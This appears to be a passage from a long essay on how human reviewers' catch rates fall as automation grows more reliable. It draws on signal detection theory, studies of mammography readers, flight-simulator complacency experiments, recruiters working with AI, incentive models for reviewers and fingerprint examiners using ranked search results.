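c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln( ((1 − p) / p) × (a / m) )

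For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best threshold is 1 + ½ ln 4, or 1.69, when 20% of cases contain an error. The average erroneous case lies 0.31 standard deviations above that threshold, so the reviewer catches 62% of errors. If the system improves until only 2% of cases contain an error, the best threshold rises to 1 + ½ ln 49, or 2.95, and the same reviewer catches 17% of errors.

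| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Catch rate | Missed errors in 10,000 cases | False alarms in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 62% | 759 | 362 |
| 2% | 1 | 17% | 166 | 16 |
| 20% | 10 | 93% | 145 | 2,352 |
| 2% | 10 | 58% | 84 | 356 |

When misses and false alarms are weighted equally, missed errors fall from about 760 to 166 because there are far fewer errors to miss, even though the reviewer now lets most of them through. Missed errors don't always fall with prevalence. If prevalence fell from 50% to 30%, the same reviewer would miss more errors than before (847 instead of 793), and the gain would come entirely from fewer false alarms.

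When a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag far more readily. The catch rate still falls as errors become rarer, but only from 93% to 58%. If prevalence drops from 20% to 2%, the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm would have to grow about twelvefold to justify keeping the old threshold.

A falling catch rate therefore does not by itself show that reviewers have become careless or lost skill. An organisation can use the formula to calculate how far the threshold should have moved, given how harmful it thinks a miss is. If reviewers have moved it further than that, they may be weighing the consequences for themselves instead. A doctor who hears complaints from colleagues about delays, but never hears about missed errors, has an incentive to set the threshold too high.

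People don't follow the formula closely. Going from 50% cancers to 1% should have raised the threshold of the radiologists in Evans's study by about 2.6 standard deviations if they weighed missed cancers against unnecessary recalls the same way at both rates. They would then have caught fewer than one cancer in ten. Their measured threshold rose by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Perhaps in the clinic they considered a missed cancer so much worse than an unnecessary recall that this nearly offset the rarity of cancer.

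Raising the stakes helps people find rare targets, but may not be enough to offset their rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a visual search experiment, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, however, prevalence had the stronger effect.

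Some misses have little to do with how reviewers weigh the consequences of each kind of error. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people miss far fewer rare targets if they can correct a hasty answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer who isn't paying attention will pass a bad draft however strong the evidence against it, so an instruction to flag more cases might not help.

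### Rare kinds of error in a queue full of errors

Reviewers may also miss one particular kind of error because that kind is rare, even when errors in general are common.

The evidence comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) compared how often each item appeared with how often players found it. The data covered 78 items and about 20 million searches, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. Half of all bags contained a forbidden item, so players had no reason to expect empty bags.

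An item's detection rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time its frequency doubled. This logarithmic relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. The players were not professionals and had less practice at recognising the rare items, which may explain part of the gap. Still, detection in the game rose steeply between frequencies of 0.15% and 1%. The seeding in Evans's study raised prevalence from 0.3% to 1%, within the same range, so it may have made the radiologists more alert than usual. If so, their usual miss rate would be higher than 30%.

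Seeding one kind of error can also make reviewers better at finding that kind but no others. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the experimenters mixed in extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback after each one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

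In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the extra trials, the better students got at finding it, and they got no better at finding a letter that never appeared. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, which may explain the improvement. They didn't inspect more of the display.

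These were simple searches by students, but they point to a problem for a hospital whose only seeded errors are wrong drug doses. Its doctors may learn to look for wrong doses, and the catch rate would then be a poor measure of how many false statements about test results they miss. Seeding also may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve the catch rate beyond what double screening achieved.

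### Announced tests for screening readers

Inventing patients takes a lot of work, and several countries instead openly test the people who read their mammograms. All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in one such scheme, PERFORMS. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes test sets of 60 cases, available twice a year, with many difficult cancers among normal and benign cases.

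The organisers take the cases from anonymised mammograms contributed by UK screening centres. As *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* explains, experienced radiologists choose the cases and outline each cancer using the biopsy reports. In 2023, an expert rechecked all 328 malignant lesions against the biopsy locations. Readers view the images in their usual clinical environment but enter their findings on a separate website, so they almost certainly know they are being tested.

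A test set provides in one sitting results on cancers that would take years to collect from a reader's own records. In a programme with about seven cancers per 1,000 women, a reader who handles 6,000 mammograms a year sees about 40 cancers, and may find out about the missed ones much later or never.

The evidence on whether PERFORMS scores reflect clinical work is mixed. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance*, found that UK readers with higher detection and recall rates on PERFORMS also tended to have higher rates in practice. Readers the scheme flagged as poor performers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for other readers. That difference of about 9% matters a great deal across a national programme but is small for judging any one reader.

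In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) found a weaker link among 83 American radiologists. Each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 later read a fifth set. Across all the sets, the correlation between the share of cancers a radiologist caught on the test and the share they caught in the clinic was only 0.15, which could easily be chance. It was 0.46 for sets with only 15 cancers and more of the difficult ones, and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers.

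The weak correlation is probably due in part to the clinical figures. The radiologists had read an average of only 26 cancers each in the three years before the first test, and some had read just 10. Even a perfect test could not correlate strongly with a catch rate based on so few cases. Harder cancers separate readers better than obvious ones, but Miglioretti and colleagues are less sure why lower prevalence should help.

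A test may also rank readers correctly but give the wrong level of performance. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Evans and colleagues found the opposite.

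Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in Gur's study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic, which may have improved their clinical results. In their own study, ten Australian readers took a test made up of cases from their own past work, with the same information available both times where possible. Their test decisions matched their original ones almost as closely as a second group's decisions matched across two sittings of the same test. Catch rates tended to be higher on the test than in the clinic, though not significantly.

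Even that tendency may come from how the team chose the cases. They aimed for equal numbers of cancers that the reader had missed and found in the clinic, which set the clinical catch rate at about 50%. Readers who were no better on the test than in the clinic would still have found some of the missed cancers on a second attempt, so they would have seemed to improve. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem because they did not choose cases based on either of the two readings they compared.

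The review *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* lists four reasons why test sets may not reflect clinical work: readers know somebody is watching, the setting is artificial, the answers are simpler than real reports, and abnormal cases are too common. Taking a test set can also change how readers perform. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set meant to help readers recognise features that don't need a recall. The 317 readers who took this set and the rounds before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards.

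The share of abnormal cases is the most serious of these problems for tracking reviewers while a system improves. An announced test contains plenty of errors even when they have become rare in the queue, so reviewers' scores on it could stay level for years while they caught a smaller share of the errors in their real work. At Evans's hospital, the radiologists would have caught 88% of the cancers in an announced test, but they caught only 70% of those seeded into their queue.

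## Flight-simulator experiments: what people miss when automation becomes more reliable

Most of the studies of screeners and radiologists varied how rare the targets were, not how reliable an automated system was. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used simple flight simulators to study the effect of reliability. They decide how often the automation fails, then count how many of the failures people notice. Every failure is a known-answer case because the experimenters planned it in advance.

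### Watching the gauges while flying by hand

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, which involved 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

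Each person used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, the automation monitored four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle. The automation usually detected this, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot it and press the right key. The experimenters told people to focus on the two manual jobs, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

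For half of the people, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes, starting with the low level for some people and the high level for others. About six people used each of these four versions. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters turned the automation off.

| Automation's reliability | Failures per ten minutes | Failures per person before the shutdown |
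|---|---|---|
| Always 87.5% | 2 | 20 |
| Always 56.25% | 7 | 70 |
| Alternating | 2 or 7 | 45 |

People caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. The catch rate with alternating reliability passed 80% after the first 40 minutes, while the rate with constant reliability stayed low. Catch rates did not differ significantly between people whose automation caught 87.5% of the faults and those whose automation caught 56.25%.

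Parasuraman's team had predicted the effect of constant automation. They reasoned that people form a view of a device when they first use it, and that this view becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. After the shutdown, when they had to find every fault themselves, the people with constant automation caught more failures than before, but always fewer than the others did.

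The rarity of failures cannot explain the gap, because both groups faced an average of 45 per person. In the group with constant automation, half the people faced 20 and half faced 70. The two groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand, and they reacted equally fast. But the 1992 report gives no false alarm rates, so some of the gap could be because one group was more willing to press a key.

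The lack of a difference between the 87.5% and 56.25% reliability levels is much weaker evidence, because it comes from only about six people per level. If individual catch rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of six would have a margin of error of about 26 points. The experiment could then easily have missed a drop of 15 or 20 points. Automation that fails twice every ten minutes is also unreliable by the standards of a cockpit or a hospital. Parasuraman and colleagues limit their claim to the range they tested.

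In a second experiment, the remaining 16 people had only to watch the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them in the main experiment because they were busy with something else. A hospital that tests its doctors on draft replies in a quiet room, with no patients waiting, may also get better results than it would during normal work.

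### One failure in half an hour

A very reliable system fails too rarely for this kind of experiment. If the automation caught 99% of the faults in the gauge task, people would see about one failure an hour. Some researchers have therefore designed experiments around a single failure.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman compared how well people caught a single failure in 30-minute sessions of a simple monitoring task, a complex one, and the complex one combined with other tasks. In the simple task and the combined tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the complex task caught it equally well in both periods.

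This experiment showed that people can become less watchful within half an hour, even if the automation has not yet failed. Being busy cannot be the only cause, since people with a single simple task also did worse towards the end. Perhaps the complex task on its own was interesting enough to hold people's attention without overloading them. The experiment did not compare levels of reliability.

If each person faces only one failure, which they either catch or miss, experimenters learn very little about any individual and have to compare large groups. They need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 50%. Repeating the failure on the same people isn't a good solution, because they know what to expect after the first one.

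The kind of failure may also matter. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied how people respond when automation first fails after a long run of correct performance, and distinguished missing advice from incorrect advice. The automation in the gauge task fails by giving no warning, whereas a language model that drafts a false statement about a patient's test results gives incorrect advice. A doctor who trusts that statement makes a different kind of error from a pilot who wasn't looking at the gauge.

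### Systems that hardly ever fail

Two experiments in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) provide the clearest evidence that higher reliability makes people worse at monitoring. People again flew by hand while watching simulated aircraft displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired. They also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and did worst on the most mentally demanding displays. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions.

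Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), describes two experiments of the same design. It adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, were worse at monitoring overall.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 1993 experiment. Reliability may matter little between 56% and 87.5% and a great deal above that range, or the earlier groups may have been too small to show its effect. But higher reliability also means fewer failures, so Bailey and Scerbo's result could partly be the rarity effect seen in the radiologists' reading queue. An experimenter could separate reliability from rarity by adding faults as the automation improves. For example, automation that catches 87.5% of 16 faults in ten minutes misses two, as does automation that catches 99% of 200 faults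 in the same time. If people still caught fewer failures with the more reliable automation, rarity over time could not be the reason, although failures would still be a smaller share of all faults.

### Complacency or a sensible use of attention

Psychologists often call this kind of inattention complacency. The coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the 1992 report quotes, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Under this definition, the assumption has to be unjustified. People who rarely check a system that rarely fails may be using their time well, particularly if they have other work to do, so we can't call them complacent without knowing how much checking would have been worthwhile.

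The 1993 experiment is a rough test of this. People who divide their attention sensibly should watch the gauges more closely, and catch a larger share of failures, when there are seven failures in ten minutes (56.25% reliability) than when there are two. There was no significant sign of this, though the groups were small. If people with constant automation were sensibly watching the gauges less, they should also have gained something elsewhere, such as steadier flying or better fuel levels, but the two groups did not differ significantly on either task.

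Both findings favour complacency as the explanation, but neither is conclusive. Fuel scores varied a lot from person to person, at least in the team's companion experiment, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Alternating reliability also gives people a good reason to keep checking, because they can't otherwise know how well the automation is currently working. Bailey and Scerbo's results could reflect either complacency or a reasonable response to better automation, since a more reliable system warrants more trust and less checking.

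People may also decide sensibly but misjudge how accurate the system is. In *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), an experiment with a decision support system, participants largely followed the rules an ideal decision-maker would follow, but they relied on their own beliefs about the system's accuracy, which were sometimes wrong. Reviewers like these would need better information about the system's errors more than reminders to concentrate.

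*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of generative AI. Its 577 participants, all American adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the tool if it kept succeeding at the same rate |
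|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids moved in the same direction as the tool's accuracy, but by much less. The last column is the success rate times 50 cents. It is only a rough guide, because success also depended on the participant's instructions to the tool and cautious people bid less. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference (average bids of 23 and 25 cents). The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people would notice a faulty diagram.

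Complacency may also overlap with ordinary lapses of attention. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), a review of this research, describes a study in which scores on a complacency questionnaire correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday mental slips (0.71). Another review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice.

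How an organisation explains missed errors affects what it does about them. Alberdi (2009) gives the example of a radar operator who misses a target that the computer failed to highlight, but who would have found it without the computer's help. Designers who attribute this to complacency may assume complacency is the main risk to guard against. But the highlighting may have drawn the operator's eyes elsewhere, in which case telling them to be less complacent would do little good.

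### Whether there were enough failures to tell

Some of these findings may have arisen because the experiments contained too few failures to measure each person's catch rate well. A person with 87.5% reliable automation faced only two failures in each ten-minute block, so their score for a block could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Before the shutdown they faced 20 failures in all. If their true catch rate was 50%, their measured rate over those 20 could fall anywhere between about 28% and 72% by chance.

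This doesn't explain the effect of constancy. Both groups had the same average number of failures, and the difference between the groups was significant in 11 of the 12 blocks. Those 11 results aren't independent, because they come from the same people, but a chance difference in a few failures would not have lasted for most of two hours.

Small samples are a better explanation for why these experiments found no effect of reliability level. They also make it risky to label any participant a complacent person, because comparing individuals takes far more cases than most participants faced, as the airport data showed.

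### When the reviewer makes a good system worse

People may defer too little to reliable machines as well as too much. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, when an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone. The article cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*, along with studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and sports betting. It suggests that people override correct advice because they feel responsible for the decision, want to contribute, underestimate the AI and trust human judgment more.

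Starke and Baber's experiment in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* fits this account. Thirty-six people looked for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important information. Some learned that the system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and the rest learned nothing about how reliable it was. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically.

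As a system improves, even a few unnecessary corrections can outweigh the errors that reviewers catch. Let p be the prevalence of errors, H the catch rate and F the false alarm rate. Assume that every flagged error gets fixed, that every false alarm replaces a correct output with a wrong one, and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Review then improves on the system alone only if

F < H × p / (1 − p)

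If reviewers catch 80% of errors and 10% of outputs contain one, they fix more outputs than they spoil as long as they wrongly "correct" fewer than 8.9% of the good ones. If only 1% of outputs contain an error, that limit falls to 0.8%. Reviewers who wrongly "correct" 3% of good outputs would therefore improve the old system's results but worsen the new one's, even though they review as well as before.

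The comparison favors reviewers more when missed errors are more serious. If a missed error does ten times the harm of an unnecessary correction, the limit on false alarms at 1% errors is about 8%. In many jobs, a false alarm also leads only to a second look. A finding that people and AI together do worse than the AI alone does not show that the catch rate has fallen, because the AI may have improved faster than the people checking it.

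### From novices in a laboratory to experts at work

The participants in the gauge experiment had ten minutes of practice. Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots for either 30 or 60 minutes before a similar experiment. A radiologist or an airline pilot has years of training, knows which failures are dangerous and may lose their licence over a serious mistake. But they may also have seen a system work correctly tens of thousands of times, which no participant had.

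Some evidence suggests that the basic pattern isn't limited to novices. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, compared automation that did more of the work with automation that did less. The more the automation did, the better people performed while it was working (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but the worse they performed when it broke down and they had to take over (−0.34, from nine experiments). The trade-off was greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Most of the experiments used students. Three used experts, and their results were not unusual, but three are too few to rule out a difference.

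That analysis concerns how much work the automation does rather than how often it is right. It also measured how well people take over a task, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a separate form of oversight from noticing wrong outputs. Taking over requires knowing what is happening at that moment, while checking outputs requires detectable errors and the skill to detect them. A doctor might write excellent replies when the drafting software is down, yet miss errors in its drafts the next day.

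Taking over from automation doesn't always cause trouble either. In the companion experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual work, and showed no lasting loss when they returned to doing a task by hand. But while a task was automated, they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small deviations in the automation's performance. Each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade.

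Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study the workplaces themselves. This objection seems too strict when applied to the basic finding. If people who can easily see a failure stop noticing it within half an hour, there is little reason to assume that professionals are immune. The objection is much stronger against applying the simulator's numbers to real jobs. Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse over a few sessions, but the decline in a real job could level off after a month, continue for years, or reverse after one serious accident.

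One of the main reasons to expect reviewers to get worse is that a better system's remaining errors are harder to see. The simulator also leaves this out, because a pointer that moves away from the middle of a gauge looks the same whether the automation misses two faults in ten minutes or seven.

Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers recommend organisations test people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. That would show how the same staff respond to systems of different quality, but not how they change as one system improves. The 1993 experiment did not test this either, because its automation's reliability either stayed constant or alternated, so nobody worked with a version that got better and stayed better.

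## Recruiters, fingerprint examiners and endoscopists working with automated advice

Three studies have tested professionals instead of simulator volunteers, and each bears on a different way reviewers might get worse. Recruiters judged job applications with better or worse AI, which bears on whether reviewers see less reason to check. Fingerprint examiners compared prints from an automated search, which bears on whether they stop looking too early. Endoscopists (doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera) worked without AI after their clinics had introduced it, which bears on whether they lose skill.

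### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen applicants for a software engineering job that required mathematical ability. The recruiters believed they were working for a consultancy with a real client, but Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics. Every application was therefore a known-answer case, and the recruiters didn't know that correct answers existed for the ones that counted.

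Each recruiter judged 44 applications, one at a time, and clicked buttons to reveal parts of the CV. They judged the first four without help and the next eight with whatever AI their group had, and after each of these they learned whether they had been right. The last 32, which came without feedback, were the test. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

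Dell'Acqua randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of about 45. One had no AI, one had AI that was right about 75% of the time, one had AI that was right about 85% of the time, and one had an "AI" that reported the true answer. Dell'Acqua told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was. The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Its figure for each group with AI is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

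| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the less accurate AI made the right decision slightly more often than those with the more accurate one, but the gap was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua had also planned to score recruiters on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with their confidence in it. On that scale, the group with the less accurate AI scored 0.2 points higher (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). These recruiters may only have been more confident in their right decisions, rather than right more often.

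The times don't quite fit the title either. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI took about 50% longer. The recruiters with the 75% AI did not open significantly more sections of the CVs, so it's unclear what they did with the extra ten seconds.

Experienced recruiters, about 72% of the sample by their own description, accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI. With the 75% AI, their accuracy was about three points higher than that of experienced recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the perfect AI, the less experienced gained more, at 17 points compared with 11 for the experienced. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters thinking for themselves more often, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. However,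 each group had only about 12 less experienced recruiters.

In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, though not significantly. Ethan Mollick wrote in his popular book *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse decisions, in a passage quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*.

Collins's subtitle asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. In this experiment, it would have been better with the 85% AI. A recruiter who accepted all of its recommendations without reading any CVs would have been right 85% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than the recruiters who used it. That makes it hard to argue that recruiters relied on the better AI too much. With the 75% AI, reviewing the recommendations made almost no difference to accuracy.

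### How many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught

Dell'Acqua reports accuracy, not catch rates, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. A recruiter is right after following a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. Let A be the AI's accuracy, R the share of right decisions and G the share of recommendations that recruiters followed. Then the catch rate is

H = (R − G + 1 − A) / (2(1 − A))

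This gives a catch rate of about 52% for the 85% AI and about 95% for the 75% AI. The recruiters wrongly rejected about 22% of the 85% AI's correct recommendations and 31% of the 75% AI's.

A catch rate of 95% is suspiciously high, because it would mean that recruiters judged nearly all applications correctly when the AI was wrong but only 69% when it was right, even though their instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls. The share of recommendations followed may not measure simple agreement. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but if they are roughly right, recruiters caught a much smaller share of the better AI's errors, which the almost identical accuracy scores don't show.

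Even a real difference in catch rates could have arisen either because recruiters checked the better AI less carefully or because its errors were harder to see. Dell'Acqua could have separated these causes with an anchor set, by giving both groups some of the same wrong recommendations on the same applications.

The experiment also lasted only about an hour. Recruiters were as accurate in the second half of the scored applications as in the first, whichever AI they had. This suggests that fatigue did not affect their accuracy, but we can infer little from it about recruiters who have used the same AI for a year.

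### Why checking pays less as errors become rarer

Dell'Acqua explains the results with a model in which people check a case only if they doubt the AI enough to justify the effort. They always check if the AI is useless, and the model assumes that checking always reveals the truth. A perfect AI doesn't need checking. Between these extremes, a more accurate AI can make the final decisions less accurate because people check fewer cases.

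Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, make a related argument about pay, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the argument to a wider range of payment schemes.

Let p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong and e the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1. A reviewer who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the employer pays R for each right output, the reviewer can expect to gain

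R × (1 − p(1 − q(e))) − c(e)

A little more effort raises the expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and the cost by c′(e), where the dash marks the rate of increase. A self-interested reviewer adds effort until the two are equal. To keep effort at e, the employer therefore has to pay

R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

The error rate p is in the denominator, so the pay has to rise tenfold when errors become ten times rarer.

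In a simple case that Yin and colleagues use, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e) = e, and the effort costs the reviewer c(e) = e²/2. If that cost is in dollars, getting the reviewer to catch 80% of errors requires paying $8 for each right output when 10% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and $80 when 1% are wrong, though the effort costs the reviewer only 32 cents. The employer has to offer so much at the 1% error rate because a reviewer who does nothing already collects the reward 99% of the time.

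More elaborate payment schemes don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on how accurate the outputs are, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero. But their lower bound for all payment schemes grows far more slowly. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, so it only doubles as errors fall from 10% to 1%.

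The recruiters' $20 bonus gave them little reward for checking the AI's advice. Spread evenly over 32 applications, it comes to about 62 cents for each right decision. Catching every error would therefore be worth at most 9 cents per application with the 85%-accurate AI and 16 cents with the 75%-accurate AI. Ten seconds of a recruiter's time cost about 11 cents at the average hourly rate. By these figures, spending an extra ten seconds was worthwhile only with the less accurate AI, and only the recruiters using that AI did so. This may be a coincidence, since the employer was already paying for the hour.

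The argument depends on some strong assumptions. Pay cannot fall below zero, so the employer can reward reviewers for correct outputs but cannot fine them for wrong ones. An employer who could take $80 from a reviewer for each missed error would not need to pay $80 for every correct output. A doctor who may lose a licence over one serious mistake faces a similar penalty. The model also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's work, asserts that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but offers no measurements to support this.

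If keeping people vigilant becomes too expensive, an employer may sensibly delay adopting a better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to focus.

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution, similar to seeding. The employer deliberately makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects one. In the example above, a reviewer indifferent to risk then puts in effort ρ × b, however rarely the AI fails on its own. With sentinels in 2% of tasks and a bonus of $40, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and earns an average bonus of 64 cents per task.

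Sentinels achieve this because they always contain an error. An ordinary spot check would not, because the AI will have got nearly all of the employer's random sample of tasks right, and a reviewer who did nothing would score almost as well as a careful one. In the model, reviewers must also know how often sentinels occur but be unable to recognise them. The resulting catch rate applies only while the sentinels and bonuses continue, as with the projected threats at airports.

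The incentive argument also predicts that a decline would appear in the scores as a lower d′, not just less readiness to flag, because reviewers who put less effort into each case gather less evidence about it.

### Fingerprint examiners and the order of the list

When the police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, they can search a database for similar ones. The software, an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), returns a list of candidates with the most similar first. A human examiner then compares each candidate with the print from the scene, known as a latent mark, and decides whether they come from the same finger.

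In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) investigated whether the software's ranking influences that decision. Dror and Wertheim (2011) describe the method in a longer account for the US Department of Justice, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

The researchers took 160 latent marks of medium or low quality, each with a known match. For every mark they generated a list of 10 or 20 similar prints from other people. They made five versions of each list, one without the match and four with the match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

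The 23 examiners, all qualified to testify in court, received these lists through the software they used for remote work and did not know they were in a study. Different examiners saw the same mark with the match in different positions on the list. Most lists contained no match, as in real casework. Examiners had to judge each candidate a match, a non-match or inconclusive. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of about 55,000.

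The position of the match in the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by excluding the right print or by calling it inconclusive. The effect was strongest when they spent little time on the comparison. Examiners were also more likely to make a false identification, matching the mark to the wrong person's print, when that print was at the top of the list. Some did this even though the right print was further down. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners also spent longer on whichever print came first.

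In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners during 1,444 difficult comparisons. When an examiner missed an identification that most others made, the comparison tended to be shorter and the examiner had looked at fewer regions of the prints. Haste may not have caused the misses, since an examiner who sees no resemblance has less reason to keep looking.

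A search that usually ranks the match first gives examiners a good reason to stop early. If a fifth of ten-candidate lists contain a match, and the software puts it first in 90% of those, the first candidate has an 18% chance of being the match and each of the others has only about a 0.2% chance. The formula from the discussion of breast screening gives the best threshold at each position for an examiner with a d′ of 4 who considers a missed match and a false identification equally bad.

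| Share of matches ranked first | Catch rate for matches ranked first | Catch rate for matches lower down | Missed matches in 1,000 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 68% | 16 |
| 99% | 95% | 46% | 11 |

When the software improves, this examiner misses fewer matches overall but misses more than half of those the software ranks low. A laboratory would not notice this if it took its test cases straight from the software, because nearly all of them would have the match at the top of the list. To detect the problem, it would have to move some matches down the list, as the researchers did.

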